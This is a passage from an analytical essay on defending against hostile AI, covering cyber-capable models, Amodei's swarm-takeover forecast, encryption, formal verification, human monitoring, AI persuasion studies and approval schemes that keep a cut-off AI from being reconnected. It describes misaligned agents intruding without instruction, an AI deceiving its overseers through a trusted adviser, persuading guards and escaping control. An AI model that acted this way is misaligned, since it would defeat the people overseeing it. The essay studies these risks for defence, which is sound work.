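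On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could no longer rule out "critical" cyber capability in Astra, a model it had not yet released, because tests had shown so much progress. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model reaches that threshold if, without human help, it can find zero-days of every severity in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks from them. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets when given only a general goal. OpenAI had rated its earlier models no higher than "high", the level below.

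By 1 September OpenAI had decided that Astra did meet the threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model found unknown flaws in a hardened browser and a hardened operating system and built working attacks on both. These results show that an AI can still find flaws in software that skilled engineers have spent years protecting. But the tests were led by experts and covered particular products, so they don't show that Astra could break into any given company.

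OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release to strengthen its safeguards. In tests with jailbreaks, which are requests designed to get around a model's restrictions, Astra refused 91.5% of requests for forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But if each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, an attacker would still succeed after about 12 attempts on average. The company therefore adds programs that monitor for misuse across conversations, and it planned to give the model's most advanced cyber abilities first to a small group of testers and then to defenders.

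Restricting access to dangerous models can only postpone the problem. Lawfare, a publication on national security law, argues that governments should prepare for a world where anyone can run a Mythos-level model on a desktop computer, and that keeping dangerous models from criminals is "an unwinnable battle". On that view, delay helps only if defenders use the time to fix flaws.

### Amodei's forecast and its critics

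In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive considers a group of AI agents as misaligned as those behind the July 2026 intrusions but more capable (Amodei, 2026). He fears that within 6 to 12 months such a group might be able to seize "the entire internet with a persistent botnet", a network of hijacked devices that follow an attacker's commands. He puts the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars. He published the essay on 12 September, so the forecast period ends between March and September 2027, and nobody can check it yet.

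Amodei wants the industry to slow down for two reasons. AI progress has accelerated because AI increasingly helps build the next generation of AI, and the July intrusions showed that agents could cooperate in attacks nobody had asked for. *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm could ‘take over the entire Internet’* (Franzen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, largely agreed about slowing down. Amodei's reasons are grounds to expect more capable agents, some of them misaligned, but they don't explain how the agents would capture the internet or keep it.

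Ciaran Martin, the former head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, called the forecast "not a credible warning" for this reason. *The AI hacking apocalypse is not inevitable* (Johnson, 2026) reports his complaint that Amodei doesn't explain how the break-ins would work, how the botnet would survive or how it would escape law enforcement. Numa Dhamani of the security company iVerify adds that the internet is made up of very different networks and technologies, which makes a single takeover hard to imagine. In *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026), she says it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice.

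Real botnets are tiny by comparison. 字母榜's *阿莫迪所说的“僵尸网络”到底有多恐怖？* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that Mirai, which hijacked cameras and other household devices ten years ago, captured more than 65,000 on its first active day and over 600,000 at its peak. It also reports that in March 2026, American, German and Canadian authorities acted against four botnets that had infected more than three million devices between them. Even that total is only about 0.3 per cent of a billion devices, and the internet connects many billions.

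Speed alone would not set an AI swarm apart from earlier attacks. According to MalwareTech, the Morris worm of 1988 infected a tenth of the internet within a day. The number of computers infected by SQL Slammer in 2003 doubled every 8.5 seconds at first, fast enough to turn one infection into a million in under three minutes. The diversity of computers kept both worms from taking over the internet, because each could infect only machines with particular flaws. A swarm that kept discovering new flaws could get past this protection, although AI agents work far more slowly than a simple worm.

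Critics also doubt that a swarm would have enough computing power. Matt Tait, formerly of the British signals intelligence agency GCHQ, says there is "zero chance" that Anthropic's best models could copy themselves and run elsewhere, because the necessary machines exist almost only in data centres. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, says defenders have a clear constraint on such attackers that they never had on botnets, because companies can monitor and cut off an attacker that uses their commercial models, and one that uses an open model still has to pay for computing.

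This objection is strong if the AI runs on hijacked cameras but weaker if it only controls them. The devices in a botnet could run small, ordinary programs while the AI stayed in a data centre. Anthony Aguirre, who leads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with dangerous technologies, told ABC News (*Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios*, 2026) that an AI might rent that computing power from a cloud company without its makers' knowledge. Defenders would then have to find the right customer among many, which is difficult but much easier than cleaning up millions of devices. The AI would also have to keep paying its bills without attracting attention.

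Amodei's figure for the damage is easier to defend than the idea of capturing the whole internet. Rahul Madduluri of the security company Doppel told Sabin that swarms could already cause many billions of dollars in damage, and would need to compromise only a few widely used software providers to affect the whole world. In 2024 one security company's faulty update grounded flights and disrupted hospitals, banks and government offices around the world. The internet's variety gave little protection against this common-cause failure because so many organisations relied on the same supplier. The company worked to end the disruption, which an attacker would try to prolong.

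Keeping control would be harder than causing damage. Police and companies dismantled Emotet, a botnet of 1.6 million computers, in 2021. But WannaCry still spreads between neglected machines years after Hutchins disabled its harmful part. A botnet may therefore survive on neglected machines for a long time without controlling anything that people can't work around. Even if Amodei is right that a swarm would do enormous harm, he could be wrong that people would lose the internet to it.

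### Whether defenders win in the long run

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain Ethereum, is more hopeful. The scenario *AI 2027* describes an AI takeover within a few years, and in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) Buterin argues that it underestimates how much defences could improve in that time. He argues that computer security will eventually favour defenders strongly, and that the rapid progress that alarmed the scenario's writers could bring this about.

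The main argument for Buterin's view is that fixes accumulate, because each one permanently removes a method of attack. Maintainers can also run the best available AI over a program before they release it. The main argument against his view is that people keep writing new software. Suppose a program gains ten new flaws a month and defenders remove 5% of the existing ones each month. The number of flaws settles at 200, because 5% of 200 is ten. If AI lets defenders remove half of the flaws each month, the number settles at 20. But if people also use AI to write so much new code that they add 100 flaws a month, it returns to 200. Buterin's optimism therefore depends on people using AI to write safer code as well as more of it.

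Even if he is right about the long run, an attacker may strike before then. In the meantime, MalwareTech advises arranging networks so that one break-in gains the attacker little. According to the security company CrowdStrike, criminals in 2025 took 29 minutes on average to get from the first computer they entered to another one or to wider privileges. The fastest took 27 seconds. If a company needs 30 minutes to approve and complete its response, the average attacker will have extended their access by then, even if the alarm was instant. MalwareTech therefore recommends automatically cutting off the affected computer and user account when there are clear signs of a break-in, since people can easily reconnect a computer but can't undo the theft of its data.

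He thinks it matters even more to have defences in place before an attacker arrives. Companies can divide a network into parts that cannot contact one another, give each account only the permissions it needs and store passwords where a hijacked computer can't reach them. These measures don't get weaker as the attacker gets faster. He also doubts that criminals use AI much, though Sabin reports that researchers at Google and Anthropic had just described several groups using swarms of agents. His advice holds either way, because a barrier between two networks obstructs people and AI agents alike. If an AI could find flaws in the barrier itself, though, defenders would want something stronger than good engineering.

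### Encryption

Some defences rely on mathematics, so the defender doesn't have to be cleverer than the attacker. Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. A modern key may be a random 128-bit number, which has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible values. A machine that tried a billion billion keys a second would take about ten trillion years to try them all. A superintelligence would be no better than anyone else at guessing a random number, so it would need a method that doesn't rely on guessing.

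In the 1940s, the mathematician Claude Shannon proved that one encryption method, the one-time pad, cannot be broken even with unlimited computing power. Each letter of the message is combined with a random letter of the key, so every message of the same length is an equally possible solution. This requires a key that is truly random, as long as the message, secret and never reused, which makes the method too cumbersome for most purposes. Everyday encryption uses shorter keys and is secure only in the sense that nobody knows a practical way to break it.

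Many websites and companies prove their identity using RSA, which relies on the difficulty of factoring large numbers. The owner of a key multiplies two large secret prime numbers and publishes the product, and anyone who can work out the primes can impersonate the owner. Since 2020, the record for factoring one of the test numbers published as factoring challenges had been 829 bits. It was broken twice in 16 days in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (2026). Eric Lu of the AI company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its Devin agent, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic factored an 896-bit number with Claude. Weis said that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys.

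The agents achieved this by adapting existing open-source software to graphics processors and running it on idle machines. They did not find a new way of factoring. The work that the best published method needs for a large number *N* grows roughly as

exp(1.92 × (ln N)^(1/3) × (ln ln N)^(2/3)).

This formula gives only a rough comparison between sizes, but the differences are large enough that the details hardly matter.

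| Length of the number | Estimated work, compared with 829 bits |
|---|---|
| 829 bits (record until September 2026) | 1 |
| 862 bits | 2.6 |
| 896 bits (record since September 2026) | 7 |
| 1,024 bits | 200 |
| 2,048 bits (the usual minimum for websites) | 230 billion |

The records show that advancing technology is making 1,024-bit keys too short, not that the principle behind RSA has failed. Doubling a key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits makes the owner's slowest calculations take about eight times as long and the attacker's about a billion times as long, which is an unusually large advantage for the defender. But somebody still has to replace the short keys, and on old equipment that is as difficult as any other fix.

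The principle would fail if someone found a method whose work grew much more slowly with the length of the number. If the work grew only as the cube of the length, breaking a 2,048-bit key would take eight times as much work as breaking a 1,024-bit one, and longer keys would add little protection. A large quantum computer could run a method of about this kind, so governments and companies are replacing RSA. No one has proved that no such method exists for ordinary computers.

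The security of everyday encryption is tied to P versus NP, a major open problem in mathematics. It asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. A November 2026 Yam News report on the Millennium Prize problems lists it as still open. If the answer were yes, and the method were fast in practice, nearly all everyday encryption would fail. If the answer were no, factoring might still turn out to be easy. A defender who relies on everyday encryption is therefore betting that the attacker won't make a mathematical discovery that many mathematicians have sought without success. An AI far better at mathematics would have a better chance of making it.

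An attacker would usually try to get around encryption rather than break it mathematically. Encryption protects a message on its way between two computers but not on a computer that has decrypted it, and it gives no protection if the attacker steals the key.

### Splitting a secret among several people

Defenders can make a key harder to steal by dividing it. In 1979 the cryptographer Adi Shamir published a method that splits a secret into shares so that a chosen number of them recovers it and any smaller number gives no information about it. If two shares are to be enough, the method uses a straight line. For a secret of 7, the owner draws a line with height 7 at position 0 and a random slope, say 3. The shares are the heights at positions 1, 2 and 3, which are 10, 13 and 16. Any two holders can draw the line and read the secret at position 0, but one holder can't, because lines through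 a single point can have any height there. Real systems use remainders after division by a large prime, so that every secret remains exactly as likely as before to someone with only one share. To require more than two shares, the owner uses a curve with more bends.

Unlike the security of everyday encryption, this guarantee does not depend on unproved assumptions about what is hard to compute. If three of five shares are needed and an attacker has an independent 10% chance of stealing each one, the attacker has about a 0.9% chance of getting the secret. But the mathematics does not establish that the thefts are independent. If a tenth of thefts come from a flaw in a device that all five holders use, that flaw alone gives the attacker a 1% chance. The same false request might also fool all the holders.

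An AI company could split the key that protects a model's weights into shares held by different parties, so that no single employee or AI agent could copy the weights. But the company has to decrypt the weights to run the model, and an attacker that controls the computer where this happens doesn't need the key. For some tasks, such as signing an order, newer methods let the holders use their shares together without assembling the key in one place. A holder can still approve an order that she shouldn't, and if approval requires three of five holders and three lose their shares, the rest can't approve anything.

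### Proving that a program is correct

Formal verification is a machine-checked proof that a program meets its specification, an exact statement of what the program should do. The proof covers every possible input, including those no defender has thought of. Testing can't do this, because even a program that adds two 64-bit numbers has about 3.4 × 10^38 possible inputs. Testers can try only a tiny fraction of them, and an attacker needs only one that fails.

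It doesn't matter who writes the proof, because a small program called a proof checker checks each line and rejects any step that doesn't follow from the rules. Defenders could therefore ask an AI they don't trust to write both a program and its proof, and use the program only if the checker accepts the proof. Even a very clever AI can't get a false proof accepted unless the checker has a flaw, and flaws are easier to rule out in a small program. This is one of the few ways people could safely use the work of an AI more capable than they are.

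The best-known example is seL4, the core of an operating system, which keeps the programs on a computer apart. Klein and colleagues (*seL4*, 2009) proved that its roughly 8,700 lines of C code do what the specification requires. The proof took about 200,000 lines, or 23 for each line of code, and years of expert labour. At that ratio, a system with ten million lines would need a proof of 230 million lines. AI could make proofs much easier to produce. Defenders also don't have to verify everything, because if a verified core keeps programs apart, a flaw in one needn't expose the others.

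The US military tested this approach on an unmanned helicopter. Hartnett's *Hacker-Proof Code Confirmed* (Quanta Magazine, 2016) reports that hackers were given control of one part of the helicopter's computer system and six weeks to take over the rest, but failed. A six-week test by people can't show what a superintelligence would find, but limited skill wasn't the only reason the hackers failed, because the proofs had ruled out many of the attacks they might otherwise have tried.

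The usual objection is that a system can fail in ways its proof doesn't cover, for example because the specification is wrong. If a programmer requires only that a sorting program's output be in order, a program that always returns an empty list meets the specification, because an empty list counts as ordered. The programmer also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input. In a large system the missing requirement may be much less obvious, and an attacker that understood the specification better than its writers could look for it.

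*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca et al., 2017) looked for such failures in three verified systems and found 16 bugs. All arose from mistaken assumptions about the systems' surroundings, errors in specifications or faults in the verification tools. This supports the objection, but none of the bugs was in the parts the proofs covered, which also shows how much the proofs had achieved. Defenders know what the proofs leave uncovered and can concentrate their testing there, although an attacker can read the proofs' assumptions too.

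Such proofs rest on assumptions about hardware. In 2018 researchers disclosed that many processors could leak secrets through small differences in how long operations took. A proof that treats a processor as a perfect calculator can't rule out such a leak, even if every line of the program is correct. Engineers can also verify parts of a processor's design, but they still have to assume that the factory built what they designed.

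The other large assumption is that attackers won't trick users. A verified program will carry out an authorised person's order exactly as specified, even if an attacker has tricked that person into giving it.

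## People as a layer of defence

Monitoring alarms, shutdown switches and keys split among several people all depend on someone's decision. Companies and governments want this partly because a person may notice that a request makes no sense in the circumstances, and partly because they want someone to be accountable for mistakes. But an attacker can persuade, deceive, bribe or threaten people. People are also slow, tire of alarms, and may disagree about whether an alarm is real. A remedy for one of these problems may not fix another; practice at spotting false claims, for example, does not help an official whose family is in danger.

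### Watching a system that rarely fails

The psychologist Norman Mackworth published an early study of human monitoring in 1948, after wartime radar operators had missed signals late in their watches. He asked people to watch a pointer that moved around a dial in small steps and to report an occasional double step. They missed noticeably more double steps after the first half-hour.

People also miss things more often when those things are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (*Rare items often missed in visual searches*, 2005) had people look for a tool in cluttered pictures. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, and 30% when only one picture in a hundred did. An attack by a hostile AI would probably be much rarer than that.

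A dependable machine can make its supervisors careless. In a 1993 experiment, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh gave people several flight tasks to do while an automatic system watched the engines. People caught 82% of the system's failures when its reliability kept changing, but 33% when its reliability stayed the same. People whose only task was to monitor the system did much better, so a company can improve human monitoring by giving monitors fewer other duties.

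Hospital monitors can raise too many false alarms. Drew and colleagues (2014) counted more than 2.5 million alarms in 31 days among 461 intensive-care patients, and 89% of the heart-rhythm alarms they checked were false. Even an accurate monitor can produce this problem if attacks are rare. Suppose an AI monitor reviews 10,000 actions a day, wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones and catches 99% of attacks. With one attack every 100 days, staff would receive about 10,000 false alarms for each true one, so someone who dismissed every alarm without reading it would be right 99.99% of the time.

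Airport screeners rarely see real weapons, so airports insert images of fake ones into luggage scans. This keeps screeners in practice and shows managers who is missing things. AI companies could test their reviewers in the same way. Reviewers' slowness is harder to fix, which is one reason for the automatic cut-offs that MalwareTech recommends.

Even if everyone reads an alarm, they may not act on it. In January 1986 engineers at the company that made the space shuttle Challenger's boosters advised against launching in cold weather. Their managers overruled them, and seven astronauts died. But acting on every alarm can also be disastrous. In September 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a warning of American missiles was false. The right response therefore depends partly on how much harm acting on a false alarm would do. Pausing an AI for an hour usually does little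 harm, so a company can pause first and argue afterwards, as OpenAI's 30-minute rule requires.

### How persuasive AI is in conversation

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* (2025), Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues had 900 people debate a political or social question for about ten minutes with either another person or OpenAI's GPT-4. Some opponents received six facts about the participant, such as age, education and political affiliation. GPT-4 with these facts raised the odds of greater agreement by 81%, compared with a human opponent who lacked them. If a human had a 50% chance of getting someone above a given level of agreement, GPT-4 with the facts would have a 64% chance. Without the facts, GPT-4 was not clearly more persuasive than humans.

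The paper originally reported that the personal facts made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive. In *Author Correction* (2026), Salvi and colleagues withdrew that finding because of a calculation error. The difference might be due to chance (P = 0.07).

A much larger experiment suggests that personal information makes AI only slightly more persuasive. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, tested 19 language models on 76,977 British adults and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a statement from 0 to 100 before and after a conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average. On average, the AI moved opinions 9.4 points more than they moved in a control group, and the most persuasive combination of methods moved them 15.9 points more. Personal information added less than half a point. A month after talking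 to GPT-4o, another OpenAI model, participants retained 36% to 42% of the change.

Of the eight persuasion strategies the researchers gave the models, supplying many facts worked best. It had an effect of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 when the models were simply told to be persuasive. But it also made their claims less reliable. With this instruction, 62% of the claims made by one version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% otherwise. The false claims do not seem to be what persuaded people, because telling a model to invent information did not make it more persuasive. The models apparently made more mistakes because they made more claims.

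*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI with skilled human persuaders. The study recorded 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people and offered the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000. The debaters, who included four world champions, chose the issues.

| Human persuaders | Number | Change in opinion they produced (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
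|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coaching let debaters practise against the AI and see what it would have written in their place, but it did not reliably improve their results. The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters only when the researchers held it to about the debaters' speed and length. Normally it wrote 294 words in under a second, while a debater wrote 54 words in 95 seconds. Under the limits, it also made only about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Defenders could therefore limit how much an AI may write to the people who guard it.

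Five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to a level too small to detect. This decline would not hinder an attacker that needs one signature today, but an attacker that needs lasting support would have to keep persuading people.

*A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) pooled existing comparisons of AI and human persuaders and found almost no average difference, though results varied widely between studies. Some comparisons also give the AI more opportunity to persuade. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (2026) reports that every model it tested on immigration was more persuasive than a human advocate, but the human appeared in a video of 30 to 60 seconds, while the chatbots typically wrote 614 words and could answer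 objections.

### From a changed opinion to a broken rule

No one in these experiments was asked to break a rule. The participants had agreed to a paid conversation and lost nothing by changing their answers. An official who guards an AI could lose their career for breaking a rule, may expect attempts at persuasion, and can end the conversation to ask a colleague.

AI can persuade people to take easy actions as well as to change their opinions. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran two experiments with 14,779 British adults. Talking with an AI for about seven minutes raised the share who signed a real petition by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in the other. But the methods that changed the most opinions did not win the most signatures, and most of the extra signatures came from people who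 already supported the cause. A large change of opinion is therefore poor evidence that someone will act on it. If guards respond as these participants did, an attacker would have more success with a guard who already sympathises than with one it has to convert.

An AI also can't change people's views on a subject unless they discuss it with the AI. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 Americans an AI assistant for everyday use. For some of them, the assistant argued against their view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. After eight weeks, this group's views had moved by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 that one openly persuasive conversation achieved. Only 60% of the group had any conversation that mentioned the subject. Even if the whole effect came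 from those people, it would average about 0.057 among them, less than a sixth of the effect of the open conversation. An attacker would be much more persuasive if it argued openly instead of hiding its purpose, but it would also be easier to notice.

Averages may still make guards look safer than they are, because an attacker that can choose whom to approach needs to persuade only the most persuadable guard. A 13-point average change could mean that everyone moved 13 points, or that about one person in eight moved the full length of the scale. In the contest with the debaters, 48% of people who had opposed the assigned position supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24–34% after talking to humans.

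Deception may be easier still, because an official need not knowingly break a rule if the attacker supplies false facts under which the rule permits the action. *Import AI 414* (Clark, 2025) describes a quiz experiment in which Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet was better than humans at steering people towards both right and wrong answers. People are also poor at noticing when an AI misinforms them. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues found almost no relation between the share of a persuader's claims that were false and how far people felt the persuader had lied.

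Training may make people somewhat harder for an AI to persuade. In *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026), people who had played the part of a language model in training had 42% lower odds of being persuaded by an AI, which would reduce a 50% chance to about 37%. The result was barely statistically significant, and the scenarios involved choices such as donations and hotels. An official would still do better to check an important claim than to rely on their ability to resist persuasion.

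### Bribes, threats and willing insiders

*my brush with superhuman persuasion* argues that the most effective persuasion is a credible bribe or threat, because the target does not have to believe in the cause. This is plausible, but an AI would need money or a secret to exploit, and each person it approached would be a witness to the attempt.

Some insiders need no persuading. Herbig and Wiskoff studied 150 Americans involved in espionage against their country between 1947 and 2001, and found that nearly two-thirds had volunteered. Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent, offered his services to Soviet intelligence and sold secrets on and off for more than twenty years. His brother-in-law, who also worked for the FBI, reported his suspicions to a supervisor in 1990. The supervisor took no action, and the FBI did not arrest Hanssen until 2001.

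*A Worst Practices Guide to Insider Threats* (Bunn and Sagan, 2014) warns organisations not to assume that background checks will find every traitor or that insiders will never conspire. In 1984, two of the Indian prime minister Indira Gandhi's bodyguards killed her together. Both were Sikhs angry about the army's attack on the Golden Temple, their religion's holiest site. The second guard did not protect her from the first because they shared this grievance.

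These cases are a reason to limit how many people have access. If one employee in a thousand would help a hostile AI, a company with 3,000 employees has a 95% chance of employing at least one. If only 20 employees can approve a dangerous action, the chance that any of them would help is about 2%. A smaller group is also easier to protect from threats, but the attacker has fewer people to study, and losing even a few of them may leave nobody able to respond at night.

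### The dispute over super-persuasion

Some writers expect a superintelligence to be far more persuasive than any human, an ability they call super-persuasion. One argument is that different people fall for different salesmen, politicians and cult leaders, so a system that combined all their methods might succeed with almost anyone. Another is that a system with a good model of a person could rehearse a thousand conversations before starting the real one, much as the Go adversaries practised against a frozen copy of KataGo.

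The forum essay *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* argues that an AI would not need to be much better than humans at persuasion. Napoleon and Lenin won control of whole countries, so an AI could back several ambitious people and concentrate on those who made progress. It answers the objection that such leaders owed their success to unusual times by saying that an AI could wait for a crisis. That is a fair answer, but waiting would give defenders years to notice. The argument also leaves out the many equally ambitious people who failed.

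*Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* gives a more convincing account, in which the AI hardly seems to be persuading anyone. In its example, a politician has an AI adviser whose advice is nearly always excellent. One day it falsely tells her that a trusted human adviser is working against her. A think-tank report, her chief of staff and letters from voters all seem to confirm this, but an AI has influenced each of them. She has no more reason to doubt this claim than the hundreds of true ones before it. Officials who check everything might also lose ground to rivals who trust their AIs and move faster.

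The essay limits its claim to slightly outrageous beliefs. According to the essay, an AI probably could not convince people that 1 + 1 = 3. Politicians already depend on experts with interests of their own. Generals may exaggerate military threats, for example, and ministers learn to discount what they hear. That experience is less reassuring if all their other advice comes from the same AI.

*levels of superpersuasion* ranks persuaders from worse than human to able to control a person's every movement, with an ordinary salesman and a charismatic leader in between. Its author would be surprised if an AI surpassed a charismatic leader who could tailor the message to each of a great many people, and notes that clever prisoners rarely talk their way out of prison. A superintelligence that can only send text may lack the information to predict a person exactly, and may be unable to offer things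 that human persuaders can, such as friendship or a job.

Prisoners do sometimes escape by charming or deceiving staff. In 2015 two murderers escaped from a New York prison using tools that an infatuated employee had smuggled in. A guard delivered some of the tools hidden in frozen meat, apparently without knowing they were there. State investigators also found that staff had neglected searches and head counts. Prisons hold most clever people because guards follow routines and work alongside colleagues, and this escape succeeded where those routines had lapsed.

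Yudkowsky tried to test the question by playing an AI that asked a volunteer, through text alone, to let it out of a box. He won three of five games. But the volunteers knew it was a game, and he kept the conversations secret, so nobody can tell whether his methods would work on a real guard.

The measured trend gives little support to the strongest version of super-persuasion. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues estimated that training a model with ten times as much computing power adds about 1.6 points to its effect on opinions. At that rate, adding another 40 points would take 25 tenfold increases. Training methods matter more, since two versions of GPT-4o of about the same size differed by 3.5 points. A superintelligence might find methods that nobody has tried, so the trend does not rule out super-persuasion.

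In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin argues that people can defend themselves even against a very persuasive AI. He wants them to get information from many separate places and to have their own loyal AI advisers. The persuader would then face a person whose adviser was only slightly less intelligent than it was. This works only if the advisers are trustworthy. Buterin grants that equipping everyone in time would be very difficult, but thinks it might be enough to equip the politicians, civil servants and programmers who make the important decisions.

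In *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, Vermeer and Heitzenrater, who work in security research at the policy institute RAND, make a case that depends less on good advisers. They argue that an AI cannot be sure of persuading anyone and risks exposure whenever it tries. They recommend requiring several people to authorise an action, which would make persuasion harder still. Their argument is strongest against an AI that has to ask for something suspicious, and weaker against the politician's adviser, whose lie looks like ordinary advice.

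### Three officials and one briefing

Suppose a company has cut an AI off from its network after an alarm, and three officials must agree before anyone reconnects it. Reconnecting it would be a mistake. Each official has a 10% chance of believing a false explanation. An official who doesn't believe it has a 50% chance of reporting the attempt, and a report ends the attack.

If each official investigates separately, the chance that all three are fooled is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or one in a thousand. If all three instead rely on one briefing, and a false briefing has a 10% chance of fooling everyone who reads it, the chance is 10%, the same as with one official. The shared briefing is a common cause of failure, like the flooded basements at Fukushima.

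The AI may also try again after a failure that nobody reports. The formula for repeated attempts then gives its overall chance of success.

| Who must approve | One attempt succeeds | The AI eventually succeeds |
|---|---|---|
| One official | 10% | 18% |
| Three officials who share one briefing | 10% | 11% |
| Two who share a briefing and one who investigates separately | 1% | 1.2% |
| Three who investigate separately | 0.1% | 0.12% |

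When officials share a briefing, adding more of them helps only because more people might report a failed attempt. If even one of them investigates separately, the risk falls about tenfold. She might read the original logs or telephone the engineers who raised the alarm. But she has to know that her source is really separate, so finding out where each opinion came from is more useful than asking for more opinions. In the story of the politician, six sources that seemed to agree all traced back to one AI. An AI can also pose as several people, as a model did with fake accounts in a 2026 test.

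The company should also decide in advance which three officials must agree. If each official has an independent 10% chance of being open to the AI's explanation, the chance that three named officials all are is 0.1%. If any three of nine officials can approve, the chance that at least three are open to it rises to about 5%, and an AI that knew which ones they were could approach only them.

Requiring several people to agree protects people only when refusal is the safe choice. If three officials must agree to shut an AI down, the AI has to win over only one of them. If each has a 10% chance of giving in, the AI has a 27% chance of succeeding. The company should therefore require all three to agree before it grants an AI more power, but let any one of them stop it. This will cause more mistaken shutdowns. If each official stops the AI by mistake once a year, the company will lose three working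 sessions a year instead of one. That is usually a minor loss, but it would be much more serious if the AI were running a hospital or a power grid.

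## Hardening society in advance, and who would build the defences

If the checks around a hostile AI fail, the rest of society has to defend itself. In the scenario *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), an American company racing a Chinese rival automates its AI research and builds a superintelligence with hidden goals. In the darker of the two endings, the American and Chinese AIs secretly agree on a joint successor, Consensus-1. People trust it with most of the economy, and in 2030 it kills nearly everyone with biological weapons.

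Vitalik Buterin replied that July in *My response to AI 2027*. He expects slower progress, but accepts the hostile superintelligence and the timetable for the sake of argument. He objects that in the scenario the attacker gains enormous powers while everyone else's defences stay roughly where they are today, even though cancer and ageing are cured by 2029. He reasons that if the strongest AI can cover fields and forests with factories by 2030, the second-strongest can fit buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. He thinks people would still be in great danger, but that their defeat would be far from certain if society hardened itself first.

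### An eighteenfold cut in transmission

Buterin's main example is disease. An epidemic grows if each infected person infects more than one other on average, and dies out if the average stays below one. In a population with no immunity, this average is the basic reproduction number, R₀. Buterin suggests that cleaner air could cut transmission fourfold. Sensors that tell people within hours that they are infected, so that they can quarantine, could cut it threefold, and a general boost to the immune defences of the airways could cut it by a factor of 1.5. Together these would leave a reproduction number of

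R = R₀ / (4 × 3 × 1.5) = R₀ / 18.

Buterin's claim that even measles, one of the most contagious diseases known, would stop spreading has little margin. The usual R₀ for measles is 12 to 18. An 18-fold cut would lower that to between 0.67 and 1, so measles would die out or, at the top of the range, roughly hold steady. But Buterin's range for the total cut is 10- to 20-fold, and after a tenfold cut the reproduction number would be 1.2 to 1.8, high enough for measles to keep spreading.

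The usual range for the R₀ of measles is doubtful. *Estimating the basic reproduction number of measles in low-and middle-income settings* (Fu, Sbarra and colleagues, 2026) used 172 blood surveys from 57 countries and estimated an R₀ below 12 for 75% of the surveys and above 18 for 12%. An eighteenfold cut would therefore have been enough in about seven settings out of eight, but the estimates ran from about 1 to 147, partly because R₀ is hard to measure. For the 2025 outbreak in Texas and New Mexico, one model in *Modeling and Characterizing the Growth of the Texas–New Mexico Measles Outbreak* gives an R₀ of about 20 if 92% of people were already immune, and about 83 if 98% were.

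A disease that can't sustain its own spread still does harm. With R at 0.83, each person infected at the start leads to about six cases, including the first, because 1/(1 − 0.83) is about 6. An outbreak that began with 1,000 people would end after about 6,000 cases. The harm would depend on how many people the attacker infected directly, because the disease wouldn't keep spreading until it reached most of the population.

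Multiplying the three factors also assumes that each measure removes the same share of whatever transmission the others leave. If a quarter of infections happen where nobody cleans the air, such as in cars and bedrooms, even perfect air everywhere else cuts transmission only fourfold. The threefold cut from early warning is also hard to achieve. If 80% of infected people isolate completely once they are warned, and a fifth of transmission happens before the warning, then 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.36, of transmission remains, a 2.8-fold cut. Buterin offers all three figures as rough illustrations, without measurements.

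### What cleaner air has achieved so far

The fourfold figure for air has some support from schools. In *Increasing ventilation reduces SARS-CoV-2 airborne transmission in schools*, Buonanno, Ricolfi and colleagues (2022) compared more than 10,000 Italian classrooms, 316 of which had mechanical ventilation. *The Influence of Ventilation Measures on the Airborne Risk of Infection*, a review of such studies, reports that in the most cautious analysis students in ventilated rooms had a 74% lower risk of Covid, a 3.8-fold cut. In the best-ventilated rooms the risk was 80% lower, a fivefold cut. *Ventilation and filtration strategies to reduce respiratory infections in schools*, another review, cites a separate Italian study that found at least a threefold benefit over open windows. But nobody assigned the ventilation at random, and schools that installed it may have been more careful in other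 ways. The 3.8-fold figure also rests on only 31 infected students in ventilated rooms.

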